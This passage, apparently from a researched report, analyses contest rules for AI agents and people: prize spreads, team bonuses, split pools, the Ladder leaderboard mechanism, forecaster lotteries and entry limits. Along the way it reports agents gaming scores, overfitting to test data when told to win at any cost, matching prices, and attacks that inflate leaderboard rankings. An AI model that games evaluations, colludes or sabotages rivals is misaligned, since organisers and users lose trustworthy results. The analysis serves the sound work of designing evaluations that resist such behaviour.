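| None | 0 | 5.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| €3 | 4 | 9.8 | 3 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| €6 | 8 | 13.3 | 6 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| €9 | 12 | 16.7 | 9 | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| €12 | 16 | 18.6 | 12 | 9.5 | −0.4 |

The largest prize produced the most effort and the least output. Halving it to €6 cut sabotage by 47% but effort by only 28%. Flattening the prizes therefore reduced effort less than the theory predicts, partly because students worked even when there was no prize. An AI agent might do the same if its instructions tell it to work hard, but an experiment on students can't show that.

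Narrowing the gap between the winning and losing prizes reduces the profit from gambling and collusion but doesn't eliminate it. It can also encourage operators to enter many copies of an agent just to collect the losing prize. For example, changing the prizes from 100 and 0 to 75 and 25 halves the gap, but pays 25 to a contestant that does nothing.

### Several prizes

Dividing the prize money among several winners changes which rival is worth sabotaging. Huang, Hsueh and Zhao (2024), in *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage*, analyse three contestants of different ability who can each sabotage either rival.

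With one prize, the other contestants want to sabotage whoever is ahead. If one contestant still leads after some sabotage, its rivals gain by shifting more of their attacks onto it, until all three have the same expected output. The winner then depends only on luck, which is bad for an organiser trying to find the best agent.

If everyone except the last-placed contestant wins, contestants gain more by sabotaging the weakest rival instead. The table applies their model to three contestants whose efforts are 12, 10 and 8, and who each do half as much sabotage as work. It keeps those amounts the same under both sets of prizes to isolate the effect of changing targets.

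| Contestant | Effort | Sabotage suffered with one prize | Output with one prize | Sabotage suffered with two prizes | Output with two prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 12 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 12 |
| Middle | 10 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Weakest | 8 | 3 | 5 | 11 | −3 |

With two prizes, the strongest contestant comes out clearly ahead. But the total amount of sabotage stays the same, and the weakest contestant is sabotaged so much that it may not enter next time. The result requires certain assumptions about luck and costs, and the gap between second and last place must be large enough relative to the gap between first and second. The result is theoretical, so it is an open question whether AI agents would choose their targets this way.

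Awarding several prizes also rewards reliability. If the organiser split $1,000 equally among the top 20, the careful coding agent from the earlier example would earn $50. The risky one, with its 10% chance of coming first, would earn $5 on average.

The effect of splitting the prize on effort is harder to predict. Balafoutas, Dutcher and colleagues (2016) show that various ways of dividing the prizes are equivalent when contestants are equally able, but not when their abilities differ. Offering several prizes also makes copies more valuable, because five identical copies of a good agent can win five of 20 prizes, but only one of them can win a single prize.

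### A bonus for the whole team

An organiser can also offset the incentive to harm rivals by giving every contestant a share of what its rivals produce. In the two-contestant example, suppose the organiser keeps the prize of 100 and also pays each contestant 2.82 for every unit the pair produces. Destroying a unit of the rival's output raises a contestant's expected prize by 2.82 but reduces its bonus by the same amount, so sabotage stops. Effort doubles to 5.64 because each unit a contestant produces now also earns the bonus. Total output rises from 2.8 to 11.3, and the organiser pays about 64 in bonuses on top of the prize.

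Danilov and colleagues derive the general rule for their groups of three, in which luck raises or lowers each output by up to ε and every amount within that range is equally likely. If k is the bonus each member receives per unit of team output, Δ is the individual prize and a sets the cost of helping, the equilibrium amount of help is

help = k/a − Δ/(4aε)

A negative result means sabotage, so members switch from helping to harming once the prize exceeds 4εk, where k is the bonus. In the experiment, ε was 30, so the switch happened when the prize exceeded 120 times the bonus.

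With a prize of €12 and no bonus, students did 9.5 units of sabotage on average. With a bonus of five cents per unit to each member, average sabotage fell to zero, below the expected 6, and average effort rose from 18.6 to 21.8. Doubling the bonus raised effort to 28.9 but produced no help on average. Danilov and colleagues found that output per euro of wages was higher with a bonus than without one, but found no clear difference between the two bonus sizes.

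A group bonus costs more as the group grows. Keeping each agent's incentive the same costs ten times as much per unit of output in a group of 20 as in a group of two. If the organiser instead divides a fixed bonus among more agents, each agent has less incentive to work for it.

The closest evidence from AI agents is mixed. Adding team scores and games between teammates clearly raised cooperation in two of the three models that Tonini and Galke tested. Yadav and colleagues got a larger effect with o3 by rewarding agents directly for sharing information.

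### Two pools

Oesterheld proposes a way to keep prizes for rank without rewarding entrants for harming their opponents. The organiser splits the entrants into two pools at random. Each entrant plays everyone in the other pool, and the organiser ranks it only against the others in its own pool.

If 40 entrants are split into two pools of 20, each one plays the 20 in the other pool and is ranked against the 19 in its own, which it never plays. In the earlier example, a program won first place by giving up 10 points to make its closest rival lose 100. With two pools, the program could only harm opponents in the other ranking, so the same sacrifice would lower its score without improving its rank. This is similar to a second-price auction, where the winner's bid doesn't affect the price it pays.

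The organiser learns less about each entrant, because the number of opponents falls from 39 to 20. If luck in the draw of opponents is the main source of error, the typical error in a score grows by about 40%. The loss of opponents matters less in a large tournament, where 200 opponents are plenty, but spite also matters less there. The tournament also has two winners instead of one, and the organiser can't be certain which is better.

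Outsiders may try to settle that question. If the organiser publishes the programs, anyone can run a full tournament and publish a combined ranking. If it publishes only the scores, readers can name the highest scorer across both pools. Once a high place in a combined ranking brings prestige, an entrant again has a reason to harm the opponents it meets.

The organiser could report only how far each entrant finished behind the leader of its pool, but readers could still compare the two leaders if the pools contained similar programs. If a program that always defects trails the leader by 300 points in one pool and an identical program trails by 200 in the other, the leader of the first pool probably scored about 100 points more. Publishing ranks alone would prevent this comparison, but it would also hide whether second place was close, which gives entrants more reason to gamble on coming first.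 The design would be especially awkward for a public AI leaderboard, because developers and customers want a single list.

The design also assumes that each game is separate. If an agent remembers earlier games, a rival could persuade it to treat the rival's own pool badly and gain from the damage. Programs for the prisoner's dilemma usually start each game afresh, but agents in a marketplace may not.

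Splitting the programs into two pools doesn't stop collusion. A random split would have put about half of the Southampton team's 60 programs in each pool, so a leader in one pool could still collect points from teammates in the other, and those teammates could keep defecting against the leader's rivals. The team could also support a leader in each pool and try to win both.

Putting all of one owner's entries in the same pool would solve this problem. The entries would never play each other, so they couldn't hand over points, and harming their opponents wouldn't improve any teammate's rank. But the organiser would have to know who owned each entry. Separate owners in different pools could also still trade favours, and more easily than before, because an ally's success would no longer threaten their own rank.

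Nor do two pools discourage gambling, since each pool still rewards whoever comes first.

Softmax describes a different defence against collusion, which is to score each agent by its median payoff. In its tournament, eight language-model agents meet in pairs. Suppose an agent earns 3 points from each of six strangers and 20 from an ally. Its average rises from 3 to about 5.4, but its median stays at 3. The rule fails if more than half of an agent's meetings are with allies. It also gives agents little reason to look for an unusually good honest deal, because such a deal has little effect on the median.

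### Reporting only clear improvements

In many machine-learning contests, developers submit answers to hidden test questions and see a score each time. Some use these scores to improve their rank. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how to do this on yes-or-no questions without learning anything about the subject. The developer submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and answers each question by majority vote among them. Each of these sets is slightly better than chance on those particular questions, and the vote combines their small advantages. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) reports a simulation with 1,000 questions in which this method raised a score from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions.

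The Ladder mechanism limits how much a developer can learn from the leaderboard. The leaderboard replaces a developer's published score with a new one, rounded, only when the new score beats the old one by more than a set margin. With a margin of one percentage point, a developer can see its score rise at most about 100 times, however many entries it submits.

With k submissions and n test questions, the attack can inflate a score on an ordinary leaderboard by an amount that grows with √(k/n). Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error is at most roughly (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which barely grows with k.

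They also reran a real Kaggle contest using the Ladder, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. The ranking hardly changed, and the few swaps among the top ten could have been due to chance. So the Ladder did little harm to honest developers there. But that contest had little overfitting to prevent, so the rerun didn't show much benefit either.

The main drawback is lower precision. By Zheng's rough estimate, guaranteeing precision to ten percentage points requires about 1,000 questions, and guaranteeing it to one point requires a million. The 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified would guarantee precision only to about 13 points, which is far larger than the gaps between leading models. This guarantee covers the worst possible attack, so a smaller margin may work well in practice. But any margin leaves some real improvements unreported, which gives developers less reason to make them. Blum and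 Hardt offer a version that sets the margin automatically with a statistical test, but Zheng found a way to exploit it.

The Ladder is also vulnerable to multiple accounts. In Zheng's bound, the possible error grows with the cube root of the number of accounts, so a developer with eight accounts could double it. A developer that opened a new account for each submission would escape the rule. Blum and Hardt suggest applying the rule to each place on the leaderboard instead of to each team, so the organiser doesn't need to know who owns an account.

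A developer could eventually learn every correct answer even if the organizers hid the scores and published only exact ranks. Zheng shows that a developer with two accounts could change one answer at a time and watch whether one account overtakes the other. Each change of rank reveals a correct answer.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tested a stricter rule on Claude agents that developed machine-learning models. After each attempt, the agent learned only whether it had beaten its previous best. On all eight datasets, the resulting models did as well on fresh data as those from agents that saw full scores, or slightly better. With 5,000 test examples and 50 attempts, the rule also guaranteed, with 95% confidence, that the first reported score was within 2.4 percentage points of the true one and the score at the seventh improvement was within 4.7.

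The agents had no rivals, and those that saw full scores didn't overfit either, so the experiment shows that the rule did these agents very little harm but doesn't show that they needed it. Limiting feedback can't help once agents have the test data. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents that data and told them to maximise the score whatever it took, 38 of 102 recorded improvements looked more than 10% better on it than on fresh data.

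Ranking models on several skills weakens the Ladder, which gives a developer a new score only when a model sets a record. Suppose developers submit three models in turn. The first has error rates of 10% in coding and 90% in writing, the second has 40% in both, and the third has 90% in coding and 10% in writing. The third model doesn't set a record on the average of the two skills, so its developer gets no new score. If the leaderboard also ranks writing separately, the third model sets a record there and its developer gets a new score. Each additional weighting of the skills gives developers another chance to learn about the hidden questions.

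Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, tested an attack on leaderboards using four sets of tests for language models. The attack combined two existing models by choosing at random which one would answer each question, then used the leaderboard's feedback to improve the choices. The combined model came first on the reused questions but not on new ones in an average of 49% of trials when the leaderboard gave only a record of the best overall score, and 95% when it also published results for each skill.

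Requiring a larger improvement helped. On one of the four benchmarks, a margin of half a percentage point reduced the rate from 93% to 67% with results for each skill, and from 56% to 8% with one overall score. But larger margins also hid real progress. The attacks used thousands of deliberate submissions, and Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often the problem arises in ordinary development.

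### Choosing the winner by lottery

A contest for forecasters can keep its prize and still reward honesty if it chooses the winner by lottery. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest without some randomness can always give forecasters a strict reason to report what they believe. In their simplest lottery, each of n forecasters starts with an equal chance, which then rises or falls with their accuracy:

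chance of winning = 1/n + (own score − average score of the others)/n

In the earlier example, a forecaster who believed 80% and faced a rival reporting 90% did much better by reporting 95%. In the lottery, she has a 50.5% chance of winning if she reports honestly and a 49.4% chance if she reports 95%.

The rule that encourages honest forecasts also weakens the reward for skill. With n forecasters, each one's chance of winning is at most 2/n, so the best of ten wins at most 20% of the time. If the prize is $1,000, raising a score from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only $10 to a forecaster's expected winnings. Forecasters still gain slightly from sabotage, since lowering one rival's score by 0.1 adds about $1.

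Copies become a serious problem here, because even identical ones raise the combined chance of winning. Five identical copies of an average forecaster, entered against nine others, would together win 36% of the time.

A second version of the lottery is more likely to pick the best forecaster. There is a separate draw for each event, and whoever wins the most draws gets the prize. The best forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100% as the number of events grows, but the rise can be slow. If there are two forecasters and one scores 0.1 higher on average, that forecaster has a 55% chance of winning each draw and about an 84% chance of winning a contest with 101 events. If the gap is only 0.02, it takes about 10,000 events to reach 98%.

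This version keeps forecasters honest only if they believe that the events are independent. In tests of language models they often aren't, because one election or pandemic can affect many questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that a model could improve its chance of coming first by assuming one election result in all its forecasts instead of averaging over both. The paper says it is unclear whether current models do this, and recommends testing them on several separate periods. The simpler lottery keeps forecasters honest even when events are related.

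It is also unclear how much stakes affect language models' forecasts. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models predicted whether other models would answer questions correctly. Their accuracy was 79.1% without betting and 81.5% when they bet play money, a difference that could be due to chance. A model that doesn't respond to the prize would report the same forecast under any of these rules, but its developer could still adjust the forecasts to win.

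### Limits on entry, order and communication

An entry fee can discourage copies without a rule against them. In the contest with ten operators and a $1,000 prize, each copy cost $10 and each operator entered nine. A fee that raised the cost to $90 per copy would reduce that to one entry each. The operators would still spend $900 in total, but most of it would go to the organiser. A cap of one entry each would let them keep that money, but the organiser would have to check who owns each entry. It would also stop a developer from entering a large model and a cheap one that serve different customers. Hays and colleagues propose a method that allows both, in which developers rank their own entries in advance. Requiring logins helps against fake voters as well as fake entrants.

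In marketplaces, the organiser can remove the race to be first by collecting offers until a deadline and showing them in random order. In the earlier example of the two caterers, replying faster would then gain nothing. Better ingredients wouldn't pay either while 90 of the 100 buyers took the first offer, because spending $100 on them would win five more orders, worth $20 in total. Random order saves the money sellers would spend on speed, but they compete on quality only if buyers compare offers. Buyers also have to wait, and the platform can't sell the top position. A seller could still enter several copies of its offer to appear first more often.

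The shopping experiments that randomised the order of products tested only the buyers, because the sellers couldn't respond to the new order.

Restricting communication has had mixed results. Without private messages, Anthropic's selling agents made no explicit deals but still matched prices. In Cahyono's work-approval game, a limit on messages helped cause the problem, and Luo and colleagues largely solved it by training the agents. Communication also prevented harm among the students who exchanged messages and the Anthropic agents that agreed on a truce. An organiser who fears price fixing therefore has more reason to restrict messages than one who fears sabotage.

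The table compares the rule changes with an ordinary tournament that has one large prize. Most of the entries about incentives come from theory or from experiments with people.

| Change | Effort | Sabotage | Risk-taking | Collusion | Multiple entry | Tested with AI agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | Similar | No motive | No motive | No gain from easing off | Can encourage it | Partly, in a simulated job market |
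| Prize for reaching a fixed mark | Falls if common shocks are large | No motive | Still pays | No gain from easing off | Encourages it | No known test |
| Smaller prize spread | Falls | Falls | Pays less | Pays less | Depends on what losers receive | No known test |
| Several prizes | Varies | Moves to weaker rivals | Usually falls | Unclear | Encourages it | No known test |
| Team bonus | Rises | Falls | Little change | Less gain from easing off | Can encourage it | Partly, with team scores |
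| Two pools | Little change | No motive, if games are separate | Little change | Still possible | Safe only if one owner's entries share a pool | No known test |
| Median score | Unclear | Harder | Unclear | Harder for small groups | Less useful for passing points | Used in one tournament |
| Ladder mechanism | Small gains go unrewarded | No change | Lucky scores help less | No change | Fails with many accounts | Yes, but without rivals |
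| Lottery for forecasters | Falls | Falls | No reason to exaggerate | Still possible | Encourages it | No known test |
| Entry fee or cap | Little change | Little change | Fewer chances at a lucky score | Harder for one owner | Falls | No known test |
| Random display order | Ends the race for position | Little change | Little change | Little change | Encourages it | Only on buyers |
| Restricted communication | Little change | May rise | Little change | Fewer explicit deals | Little change | Yes, with mixed results |
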